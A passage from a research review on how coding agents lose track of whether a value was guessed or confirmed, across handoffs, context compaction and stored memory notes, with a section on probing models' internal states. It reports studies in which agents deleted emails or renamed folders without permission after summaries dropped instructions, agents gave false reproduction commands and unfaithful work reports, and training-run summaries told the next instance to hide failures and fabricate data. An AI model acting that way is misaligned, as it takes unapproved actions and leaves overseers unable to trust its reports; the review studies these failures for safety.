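None of these experiments isolates the effect of the label. A direct test would give agents the same repository with and without one added sentence, such as "nobody has checked request 8", and would include both correct and faulty work. Ideally, agents would check more wherever the sentence appears, but make more repairs only where the work is wrong. Researchers could run the same comparison with an assumption record, a structured entry for a choice that the request left open.

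The label would also have to be true and reach the next agent. In *Scrouting* (2026), one agent explored a repository and passed its findings to another, often with a command that supposedly reproduced the bug. The researchers replayed the commands from 266 such handoffs before the second agent saw them. In 174 cases the command ran without failing on the unrepaired code, so it had not reproduced the bug. Only 50 of the 266 commands were genuine reproductions. An agent's report can therefore give the next agent a false status for a finding. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that the next agent will probably read the report rather than retrace the steps behind it. Even an accurate "unverified" label may be lost. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that models dropped that status in 36 to 90% of cases when condensing claims into memory notes.

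## Settled decisions and open questions after the context is summarised

An agent can also lose track of a value's status when its context is summarised mid-session, even without a handover to another agent. Summarising doesn't change the files, so the agent still has `TAX_RATE = 0.20`, but it may no longer have the thought or message that showed whether the rate was a guess or settled.

### Two kinds of compaction

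In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) distinguish two kinds of compaction. In the more common kind, a model summarises the history. The model has to predict what the agent will need, and its rewording can change what appears settled. The other kind, mechanical compaction, uses no model and applies fixed rules, such as keeping every user message and shortening each tool call to one line. It can be combined with a tool that lets the agent search the full history on disk.

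Woolford and Suzuki compared three compactors for Pi, an open-source coding harness. Woolford wrote one of them, transparent-compact-pi, or TC.

| | Pi's default | pi-vcc | TC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Summary | Mechanical, with search | Mechanical, with search |
| User's messages | Retold by the model | First request, cut short | All, word for word |
| Agent's own messages | Retold by the model | Recent stretch only | All, word for word |
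| Agent's reasoning | Hidden from the summariser | Removed, and out of reach of the search tool | Removed, but the search tool can find it |
| Advice on trusting what remains | None | None | Treat it as earlier claims and check the repository |

None of the three leaves the agent's reasoning in the context, although that is where an agent is most likely to note that a value is a guess. With Pi's default, the summariser would receive the code with the guessed tax rate but not the reasoning behind it, and might well list 20 per cent under "key decisions", one of the summary's fixed headings.

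Other harnesses do give the summariser the reasoning. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the reasoning before summarisation in a harness called OpenCode. GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same with or without it.

### A decision the agent had not yet built

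Woolford and Suzuki's case comes from a tool that generates development sessions in bulk. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, worked for a user played by Claude Sonnet. Text copied from the terminal with the mouse had stray line breaks and spaces, and the user wanted a Pi extension to fix this. After studying Pi's code, the agent found that an extension could access the object that runs Pi's terminal display. In its reasoning, it decided to wrap that object's copy function to clean up the copied text.

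Compaction happened before the agent had written any of the extension. Afterwards, the agent concluded there were "no hooks for clipboard/selection", built a workaround and told the user that the mouse copy couldn't be intercepted. It found the route again only after the user objected.

Woolford and Suzuki froze the session just before that compaction and reran it many times, changing only the compactor. They counted a run as keeping the decision if the code it committed intercepted Pi's own mouse copy. Three instances of Claude Opus scored the code without being told which compactor the run had used, and they agreed on every run. Woolford and Suzuki had preregistered the hypotheses and tests.

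| Model | Compaction | Runs that kept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC | 24 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without its advice to the agent | 20 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without access to reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | TC without access to reasoning | 14 of 20 |
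| GPT-6.1 Terra | Pi's default summary | 0 of 20 |

The runs without compaction served as a control, since Qwen might have changed its decisions often even with the full history. It did not do so, although these runs needed a slightly different set-up to fit that history in the context window. TC did significantly better than pi-vcc (p = 0.003) and the default summary (p = 0.005). Without access to reasoning, it still did significantly better than the other two combined (p = 0.006).

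TC could preserve a decision without stating it, because the decision had affected what the agent wrote next. In the same step, the agent told the user that it would check how extensions are "wired to the TUI instance" (the terminal display), and TC keeps that sentence word for word. Of the runs without access to reasoning, 28 quoted or paraphrased the sentence, and 21 of those kept the decision, compared with 19 of the other 42.

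### How a resolved doubt came back

In six of the 15 uncompacted runs, the agent also questioned the plan, on the grounds that the copy function might be hard to intercept or that intercepting it might be fragile. In most of these runs, it resolved the doubt within a step or two because the reasons for the decision were still in the context.

After compaction, agents often raised the same doubts as before but reached the opposite conclusion. Across the three main methods, 56 runs lost the decision, and in 35 of those the agent had come to believe that an extension couldn't intercept the copy. The agents had the same evidence in Pi's code, but some read the copy function as fixed once Pi had started, while others saw a property they could overwrite. Eight of the 35 were TC runs, in which no summary had suggested that an extension couldn't do this.

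An agent's expectations when it reread the key file seem to have affected whether it kept the decision. Across all the Qwen runs with compaction, agents that had already stated the plan by then kept the decision in 65 of 76 cases, compared with 38 of 86 for agents that had not. These counts come from an exploratory analysis, so they can't show that having the plan made the difference. The agents that restated it early may have been doing better work in general.

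An agent can easily raise an old doubt about code again because the code that prompted it is still there, but the answer may have existed only in the lost history. Woolford and Suzuki point to a related result from Compact-Bench, a benchmark of code repairs. Summaries could keep the right file and the relevant code but lose the progress an agent needed to finish the repair, including which explanations it had already ruled out.

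### Mistaking the summary's verdict for a finding

Pi's default summaries also gave agents a wrong answer to the question. In 26 of 35, the model wrote flatly that an extension could not do what the agent had decided to do, and in five more it left the question open. The summariser hadn't seen the reasoning that settled the question, and it reported an investigation that looked unfinished as a negative result.

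Most agents knew they were working from a second-hand account. In 31 of the 35 runs, they mentioned compaction, or referred to the summary or their earlier work as something reported to them. Twelve doubted a particular claim and checked it, almost always one about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle. But agents treated the summary's verdict on the copy function as settled. One wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API" for intercepting the function, when the only source was the summary. Another rejected that approach "as established".

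Woolford and Suzuki compare this to source-monitoring errors in people, who may remember a claim correctly but not where they got it. An agent that makes this mistake treats a guess as a result it has checked. In the invoice service, an agent that reads "tax rate: 20 per cent" in a summary could later tell the user that it had confirmed the rate.

The verdicts' effect on what the agents built is less clear. In the Qwen runs, the summary's position on the question had no clear link to the outcome, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen steps. With GPT-6.1 Terra, all 20 summaries presented the session as a finished investigation, 16 included the conclusion that there was no supported way to intercept the copy, and all 20 runs lost the decision. The Terra agents may have relied on their summaries more, but nobody can check this because Terra's reasoning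 is hidden.

Pi's summaries already have a heading for key decisions, so better headings would not have solved this. A summary prompt reproduced in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) has separate headings for decisions, open TODOs and the user's unanswered requests. It also includes a rule that the summary must not mark the user's latest request as complete. That rule guards against reporting an open request as finished, but a summariser still can't record a decision that was missing from its input.

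### What TC's advice changed

After compaction, TC tells the agent to check the repository and "distinguish earlier claims from supporting evidence". Agents seemed to understand this instruction. One described its earlier investigation as "pre-compaction, now needs verification".

When Woolford and Suzuki removed the advice, the number of runs that kept the decision fell from 24 to 20 of 35. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18), and with 35 runs the test could have detected only a large drop. The agents did search for different things. With the advice, eight of their 37 searches of the old history were about the design or earlier decisions. Six of those returned the original plan, and five of the six agents adopted it immediately and kept the decision. Without the advice, agents again made 37 searches, but none was about the design.

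The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sentence about earlier claims, because Woolford and Suzuki also removed the explanation that the full history, including the reasoning, was still available. Agents may have stopped asking about decisions because they no longer knew they could look them up.

The advice also gives all claims from before compaction the same status, whether the agent wrote "The user confirmed 20 per cent" or "I assumed 20 per cent". An agent can check a claim about Pi's copy function by reading Pi's code, but the repository doesn't record what the user agreed to. TC keeps the user's messages, so a confirmation would still be in the context. If the agent guessed the rate and mentioned the guess only in its reasoning, it would have to notice that there was no confirmation, or think to search for one.

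### Keeping a direction and keeping a status

The experiment measured whether agents continued in the direction they had chosen, which is only indirect evidence that they remembered the question was settled. Most of the successful runs worked the plan out again from Pi's code. Of the 35 agents with a default summary, 13 built the route they had chosen before compaction, but none showed any awareness of having chosen it.

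An agent can also remember a decision and depart from it for a good reason. One TC run rediscovered the copy function and called wrapping it "the real fix", but left that for later and built a simpler command first. The run counts as a failure in the results, although the agent had not forgotten the approach. A follow-up task that depended on which decisions were settled would test more directly whether the agent tracks their status, and could also detect when compaction makes a guess look settled.

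All of this comes from one session, which Woolford and Suzuki picked because compaction had gone wrong in it. The session used pi-vcc, so the choice may have put pi-vcc at a disadvantage. Pilot runs had already shown TC ahead, so the registered tests confirmed a known difference in this case but do not show how common it is. Woolford and Suzuki say they have found only a handful of similar cases, all less clear-cut.

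They were also testing Woolford's own tool. The blind scoring is a reasonable safeguard, and three of four other models reproduced every result from the Qwen runs when they scored the same code. The analysis of the agents' reasoning is weaker evidence, because it was done after the scoring with AI help, and an agent's written reasoning can misrepresent why it acted. In an earlier study of how well agents retained facts and commitments, TC's advantage over Pi's default shrank with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol.

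### After a hundred compactions

An agent's context may be compacted many times during a long job, and each new summary draws on the previous one. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, tested an extreme case. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, in a file that was then deleted. The agent then audited 64 source files in a session that was compacted 108 times. The first summary contained none of the facts. Only two of the 108 summaries contained any, and those two contained all ten. Both came just after the agent had accidentally brought the facts back into its context with a search.

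In a second run, the harness put the facts back into the context after every compaction. Even so, 85 of the 138 summaries left all of them out, including the last 72. Across both runs, every summary contained either all of the facts or none. If the same is true of status notes, an agent may lose its whole list of unconfirmed values at once.

Other information changed instead of disappearing. The second agent lost track of which files belonged to which phase and invented a new scheme, eventually reaching "Phase 52: Files 203–206" in an audit with 16 phases and 64 files. Later summaries repeated the scheme, so the mistake became part of the agent's plan. In a pilot run, the first summary included a claim that the agent had maintained all ten facts, but none of the facts themselves.

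Saha ran each version once, with a small model and Saha's own memory tool. The count included only exact matches, so it could also have missed paraphrases, although spot checks found none. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a related problem, in which repeated compression led agents to explore things they had already established.

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 settled choices that differed from the usual ones, such as "Retry limit is 7 attempts, not the default 3", into a simulated conversation and compacted it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the choices remained after the first round, 62% after the second and 46% after the third. The model kept working without showing any uncertainty and broke the rules it had lost.

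In a separate test, Zahn and Chana asked the model about individual facts from a heavily compressed list. The model said it didn't have the information for 60% of them and invented none. Direct questions revealed the missing information, but nobody asks one before an agent sets a retry limit, so the agent can write 3 and the code will look normal.

### Rules that disappear

Instructions about how to work are especially easy to lose. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number fell to 13. The instruction was the agent's only record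 that the suggested deletions were provisional until the user approved them.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same pattern with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. Agents never broke a rule while it was in the context, but broke one in 30% of runs after compaction. Chen had three model judges check 81 runs. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the runs where it was missing from the summary, and in none of the runs where it had survived.

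The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Agents running on GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with their own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Losses were much greater for a company's own rules than for general safety norms, which models tend to follow anyway. An agreed tax rate or invoice format is more like a company rule, because a model has to be told it.

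These tests used artificial conversations, and Chen asked for very short summaries. Salle and colleagues instead studied 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover much of what it was told to build by reading its own code, but not an instruction like "don't change the tax rate without asking me".

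The same study suggests that this kind of loss can go unnoticed because benchmark scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the harness compacted the context more often. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, although the summariser's prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, leaving out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

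*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents also become less likely to follow prohibitions as a conversation grows, even when compaction hasn't removed them from the context. Agents follow requirements for longer, perhaps partly because each time they follow one, they add another example to the context.

### Approvals and restrictions that nobody gave

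Summaries can also contain permissions and requirements that never existed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested small open models on office and coding tasks with an exact record of what was allowed. In a new set of 2,138 summaries, two AI readers confirmed a false approval in 15 and a false restriction in 39. They read only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged, so there may have been more. Two people who read a sample from an earlier set found more errors than the AI readers did.

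In one case, a colleague approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. The agent's summary recorded the approval but not the withdrawal, and the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence recording the approval with neutral filler, the agent did not rename the folder in any run. Across two sets of runs, removing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120, and agents with the full history took none. Chu chose to combine those sets after seeing the results, and the reduction was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 of 48.

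False restrictions were harder to undo. In the test Chu specified in advance, removing them made little difference to how often agents asked for confirmation (119 of 148 runs instead of 126, p = 0.58). A follow-up test found a larger effect, but it depended on a few tasks. Telling the agent what was actually allowed reduced the number of runs with confirmation requests to 43. Many agents had asked for approval to act on the wrong target, and removing a false restriction gave them no information about which target was right.

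OpenAI has found more serious examples in its training runs, according to Chu. Some summaries contained instructions for the agent's next instance to hide failures and make up missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and said that better grading had lowered the rate in later training.

Many of the false restrictions seem to have begun as guesses. In 46 of 64 early cases, the agent's reasoning had already linked the action with approval, often tentatively, as in "Before publishing, I might need approval". One summary then listed "request approval" as the next step, although publishing needed none. When Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the system prompt with one specifying where such requirements come from, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8%.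 On new tasks it fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

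## How hedged claims become facts in stored notes

A compaction summary mostly affects its own session. Many agents also keep notes for later sessions, and a guess recorded there as fact can mislead all of those sessions. Much of the evidence on this comes from four papers that Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote in the summer of 2026.

### From a conversation to a list of facts

Developers can give an agent long-term memory with a library such as mem0 or LangMem. The library uses a language model to pick out information that may be useful later and save it as short, standalone statements. In a later session, the library searches for statements that resemble the current request and adds them to the prompt. The agent that reads them usually can't see the original conversation.

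Hedges are easy to lose when a claim is stored as a note. Kwon (2026) points out in *FACTWASH* that developers tune note-storing systems for cost, speed and correct answers, and that a note can do well on all three without recording who made a claim or how sure they were. For example, "The tax rate is 20 per cent" answers a question about the rate as well as "The agent assumed 20 per cent because the request gave no rate", and it is shorter.

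Models that check notes can also fail to spot misleading ones. Kwon asked two Claude models whether stored notes would mislead a later reader. Of the 20 notes Kwon had judged misleading, Haiku 4.5 missed 14 and Sonnet 5 missed 10, often reasoning that the note had kept the "core fact".

A note can also lose the evidence behind a claim. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, had models work out the price of seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, and led them to believe that the pens came to $27, which made the total $55 instead of $46. If the stored note kept only the total, telling the model that the cost of the pens was wrong didn't help, because the model no longer had the prices.

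Four of eight models then repeated the wrong total, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models declined to answer. But when the reply format required a value, the models that had declined gave the wrong one 72 to 100% of the time. They never gave it when their memory was empty. Code can also require a value, since an agent that writes `TAX_RATE =` has to put one after it. Notes that kept the prices but left out the total usually let models correct the answer, and took up no more space.

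### What the memory products stored

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, store passing remarks about Alice, an invented employee with "viewer" access, the lowest of four levels. One remark was "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Both products turned every such remark into a plain statement that Alice was an admin. A third store, which kept each message word for word, turned none of them into such a statement.

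This result is weaker than it looks. Kwon calls the remarks hedged, but the five wordings the paper lists are casual rather than uncertain, and one begins "Just confirming". The measure was also based on signs of who had made the claim, not on hedges. The word-for-word store put "user:" before each message, which counted as such a sign, so its score of zero was practically guaranteed.

Tests with real hedges are more informative. Kwon also tried Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a network of dated links. Zep stored no unhedged fact for any of 12 invented people when the input was that the person was "probably an admin", but it stored one for 11 of the 12 when the input was "rumor has it" that the person had become an admin. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon gave mem0 ten pieces of hearsay, and it wrote eight notes from them. Kwon's checking program flagged five of the notes, although about one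 in four of its flags is a false alarm. One rumour about Alice's access had become a promotion "around late July or early August 2026", a date mem0 had made up.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent replication in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They paired each of seven sets of note-writing instructions, five adapted from existing memory products, with each of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote notes on customer-service conversations that contained a claim the user had never endorsed. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave the claim more authority than its source justified.

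On average, the models stored a claim without its status in only 17.8% of cases, mainly because they left the claim out of their notes in 74%. About two-thirds of the stored claims lost their status. Kwon's finding that products drop the status of every remark is therefore probably too strong, but the problem isn't limited to Kwon's tests. One of the errors Zhan and colleagues looked for was recording the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. A note that listed the guessed tax rate as the agreed one would be an example.

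How often notes lose qualifications also depends on what the source text is about. In *FACTWASH*, 11 of 20 bad notes from conversations written to contain hearsay had lost a hedge, a source or some other qualification, compared with two of 29 bad notes from business emails. The other 27 email notes contained claims that were wrong. Kwon was the only person who labelled these notes, and gave the same label only 70% of the time when relabelling a sample.

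### How agents act on the wording

Kwon next put the false claim about Alice directly into an agent's prompt and varied the claim's wording. The agent could grant an access request, refuse it, or escalate it to a person. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
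|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, citing a "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Rumor has it Alice is an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

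The repeated 81% comes from the mix of requests. Agents that accepted the claim granted everything an admin could have and refused the rest.

Naming a source made little difference, except with Haiku. Most hedges kept the models from treating a claim as a plain assertion, but four of the five models treated "reportedly" like one. In their written reasons for granting access, GPT-4o mini and Llama never addressed the word. Sonnet nearly always pointed out that the claim was unconfirmed, then granted access anyway. An agent can therefore recognise that something is provisional and still act as if it were settled.

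Hedges worked less well when the claim was a number. In a second task, an agent approved expenses based on a note that overstated the remaining budget. When the note gave the figure without a hedge, each of the five models wrongly approved 38% of requests. Adding "probably" cut Haiku's rate to 5%, but the other four stayed at 30% or more. Saying that the figure had never been reconciled brought all five to 5% or less. For the invoice service, this suggests that "20 per cent, never confirmed" would be safer than "probably 20 per cent", though nobody has tested this on a tax rate.

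Most of these models are old, and stronger ones may interpret hedges better. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tested, granted only 5% of requests when the note contained hearsay wording such as "reportedly".

### A remark that was once true

A claim in an agent's memory can also become false without anyone tampering with it. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice became an admin and later lost that access. If the user mentioned the loss in the same conversation, mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes and the agent made no wrong grants. If the loss came up only in a conversation the product never received, the notes still listed Alice as an admin, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0's notes and 75% with LangMem's.

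In LangMem's note, the promotion was "last week", which would be wrong a month later. The test was small, with 16 requests per condition, but it shows how a settled value can go out of date while its note stays the same. The same could happen to the agreed tax rate that will change in April.

Agents also struggle to recognize when a change in one thing makes a related memory invalid. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with a stored memory, and they often missed these indirect conflicts. The best model scored 55.2%, according to *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026).

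Kwon's remedy is to give the agent a second source. When the access agent could also see a staff directory, all three models tested made every decision correctly, whether the note was right or wrong, even without a warning about the note. But the directory was always right, and Kwon gave the agent the directory's answer directly.

An agent that has to look things up for itself may not check whether a note is out of date. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, six business notes and let them check the records behind two of them. One note banned a discount, but a newer record had lifted the ban. The agents looked up that record in about a fifth of cases and followed the outdated ban in about three-quarters. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on the newer record, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145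 out of 150.

The agents were much more likely to check the same note when it didn't mention the ban, which suggests that a firmly worded rule discourages checking. Telling agents to check notes that limit what they can do largely solved the problem. That instruction wouldn't cover a value like `TAX_RATE = 0.20`, because it doesn't restrict what the agent can do.

Dates can mislead agents even when the correct value is also in the prompt. Hu and Ramachandran gave small Qwen models an outdated note alongside the correct value. The 8-billion-parameter model never followed the plain note but always followed the version designed to look most current. Errors jumped even when the note's date was only one day newer than the correct entry's. Memory products that invent dates, as mem0 did with the rumour about Alice, could therefore make a note more persuasive than the record that contradicts it.

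### Labelled fields and bracketed asides

If notes have to be short, the way they record status might affect whether it survives. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims on subjects from office projects to medicine, each with a source and a degree of certainty. Every claim came in two forms. For the guessed tax rate, they would look like this:

```
The tax rate is 20 per cent
SOURCE: the agent's own guess
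CERTAINTY: not confirmed by the user

The tax rate is 20 per cent (per the agent's own guess; not confirmed by the user)
```

Each model had to compress each note together with seven unrelated ones, into at most 25 words in some runs and 12 in others. In a separate step, the same model saw only the compressed text and the claim, and judged whether the text presented the claim as a fact, presented it as uncertain or left it out. Each model therefore graded its own work, but a checking program that used no model also found that labelled fields did better. The table shows how often the compressed text kept the claim's status.

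| Model and claims | Labelled fields | Bracketed aside | Claims where fields did better | Claims where the aside did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, original 60 | 30.3% | 14.4% | 37 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.5, original 60 | 56.1% | 40.8% | 30 | 8 |
| Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% | 38 | 1 |

The last row is from a preregistered replication. Kwon published the new claims, a prediction and a rule for judging success before running it. The agreement is impressive, although Kwon wrote both sets of claims.

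Haiku still dropped the provisional status of labelled claims about 70% of the time. Often it dropped the whole claim, which is less dangerous than making it look settled, because an agent with no note about the tax rate may ask. With the 25-word limit, Haiku turned 28% of bracketed claims into plain facts, compared with 11% of labelled ones.

Labelled notes are slightly longer, so Kwon also padded the bracketed version with an irrelevant sentence until it was the longest. The padding didn't help Haiku. It lowered Sonnet's score under one scoring method and raised it under another, so there is no good evidence that length matters. Adding labels helped both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points. Plain sentences such as "This came from the agent's own guess" did about as well as labelled fields, so a note may not need a special format if it states its status outright.

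The limits in this experiment were extreme, and the benefit was small at looser ones. Labelled fields also did poorly when two sources disagreed, because they had space for only one source. In an earlier version with ten claims, Kwon found no reliable benefit and an apparent difference between model families. Neither finding held with 60 claims. Kwon lists nine withdrawn claims, three of which had been the paper's headline. Kwon deserves credit for listing them, but they also show how easily results of this kind change with the examples.

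### Keeping a label and acting on it

The success of labelled fields seems to conflict with another result in *Manufactured Confidence*. Kwon tagged some notes as unverified, and several models ignored the tag. In the access task, the tag cut Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18% but made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When mem0 had written the note, the five models wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests even with the tag.

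Kwon's two experiments tested different steps. The experiment with labelled fields measured whether the status was still in the note after compression, and no agent had to act on it. In the tag experiment, the status was certain to reach the agent, and Kwon measured whether the agent heeded it. A marker works only if it survives compression and the agent then heeds it. If it survived 56% of the time and the agent heeded it in half of those cases, it would work 28% of the time.

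Kwon thinks agents ignored the tag because it sat beside a confident statement, whereas "probably an admin" makes the statement itself uncertain. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary the hedge's position alone. GPT-4o mini ignored a budget tag that ended with a note that nobody had reconciled the figure, yet it heeded a similar phrase in the test of different wordings.

Stronger warnings made agents escalate too often. When Kwon told agents not to trust the note and to escalate any decision that depended on it, they made no wrong grants in the access task, but they also escalated every request when the note was correct. Even the milder tag made Haiku escalate 74% of requests that it should have decided. A warning on every note, like a TODO beside every value, doesn't help an agent tell which ones are provisional.

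Kwon got better results by instructing the model to keep hedges in its notes and never turn a tentative claim into a settled one. This cut wrong grants after hearsay from 45% to 10%. Notes based on confident statements stayed confident, and the agent acted on them normally. Zhan and colleagues found a similar effect with newer models. When they made the models keep the unendorsed claim, the models lost its status in 55.8% of cases. Also asking for the speaker and the degree of certainty reduced this to 9.9%.

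Zhan and colleagues also tested both steps together, with labels stored separately from the text of the note. The label depended on who had made the claim, so an assistant's guess could not count as a user's decision. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. This is the best evidence that labels can work across both steps. But the researchers had chosen the agent's model because it followed such labels best in an earlier round, so other models would probably do worse.

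### Whether the conversation supports the note

A label may also be wrong from the start if the model misread the conversation. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 notes that models had written about long conversations, each citing the passages it came from. In nearly half of the notes, the cited passages weren't enough to support the claim. A wider search of the conversation found support for about 60% of these notes, but roughly a fifth of all the notes remained unsupported.

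One note described a person who "aspires to" set up a sports academy as "actively building" it, which turned a plan into a fact. Such changes built up as models rewrote their notes. With one model, Gemma, the share of notes that had changed whether something was described as planned, uncertain or done rose from 15.8% to 78.1% by the fourth round. Liu and Zhao caution that other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

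Having a model check each note before storing it did not solve the problem. Three models accepted roughly 60 to 90% of the unsupported notes, even when some were given more of the conversation. More detailed checking could also make a model reject valid notes. When Liu and Zhao asked Gemma to confirm four additional points, all true, the share of valid notes it accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

### Notes about code

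Unlike an agent that hears rumours about Alice, a coding agent can often check a note against the project itself. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends treating anything retrieved from memory as a hypothesis until the agent has rechecked it. GitHub (2026) built the memory of its Copilot agents around this idea. Each note contains a fact, a reason and citations to lines of code, and GitHub instructs Copilot to check those lines before using the note.

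GitHub tested its agents' memory by planting notes that contradicted the code. It reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the notes, but gives no figures. In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. That is a clear benefit, but it doesn't show whether the notes distinguished provisional values from settled ones.

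The check would make the guessed tax rate look confirmed. A note that the rate is 20 per cent would cite the line `TAX_RATE = 0.20`, which matches it. Copilot's notes expire after 28 days, according to a separate announcement by GitHub (2026), so a bad one should eventually be removed. But the agent's instructions also encourage it to store a useful note again once the citations check out, to refresh its date. Each successful check could therefore keep the guess in memory for longer. The "reason" field could record that nobody had confirmed the rate, but GitHub's example uses it to explain why the fact is useful, without saying how it was established.

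No published study seems to have tested whether notes about code preserve the difference between provisional and settled values. KC and Budathoki's handover notes had a field for anything uncertain, but their experiment didn't isolate its effect. The paired conversations that Zhan and colleagues used would suit this question well. In one version the user would give the tax rate, and in the other the agent would guess the same number. The code would be identical, so if a later agent asked about the rate only in the version where it was guessed, the difference must have come from the note.

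## What probes of the model's internal state can show

Even if an agent writes `TAX_RATE = 0.20` without labeling the rate as a guess in its code, notes or messages to the user, the model might still represent it internally as one. To find out, researchers would have to examine the numbers the model computes, usually with a probe. Nobody seems to have published a probe that distinguishes placeholders from real values, test data from live data, or guesses from confirmed values.

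A few studies come close to testing whether a model's internal state distinguishes provisional values from settled ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tests whether that state shows if a named entity is real or made up, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) tests whether it shows if a prompt looks like a test or like real use. A key that reads "replace-with-real-key" might well produce a similar signal, because it looks fake. A guessed tax rate may not, because it looks exactly like an agreed one.

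### How a probe works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in every layer. To train a probe, researchers collect activations from examples with known labels, such as 1 for guessed rates and 0 for agreed ones. They then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts the label:

```
probability = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·h + b))
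```

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. The model itself doesn't change. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the property itself rather than read it from the model's internal state. They also retrain the probe on shuffled labels to check that it isn't memorising, and compare it with a classifier trained only on the text. If the text classifier does equally well, the probe may only be detecting obvious words.

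A model doesn't always use the information that a probe can read. One way to test whether it does is steering, which pushes the model's activations along a chosen pattern. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found activation patterns that tracked how uncertain a model was about its next word, but steering along them barely changed the uncertainty. Steering along another pattern, which tracked how surprising the latest word was, did change it. Another test is patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Many studies use neither test. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), for example, describes its claims about agents as predictive rather than causal.

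### What models represent about a program

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small model on programs for moving through a grid. A probe could recover the intermediate positions, which never appeared in the text, and became more accurate as the model trained. Jin and Rinard also developed a baseline to separate what the model represented from what the probe had learned.

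*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) applied probes to real coding agents, using activations recorded from 22,714 runs of two open models on 1,231 tasks. The probes predicted whether the current code parsed, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests were failing than at the start, and whether the agent had broken a working test. The best AUC for passing all the tests was 0.83, and the signal was strongest in the middle layers.

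The probes did far better than probes trained on shuffled labels, which rules out memorising. But the agents had often just run tests, so the probes may partly have been detecting test results that were already in the conversation.

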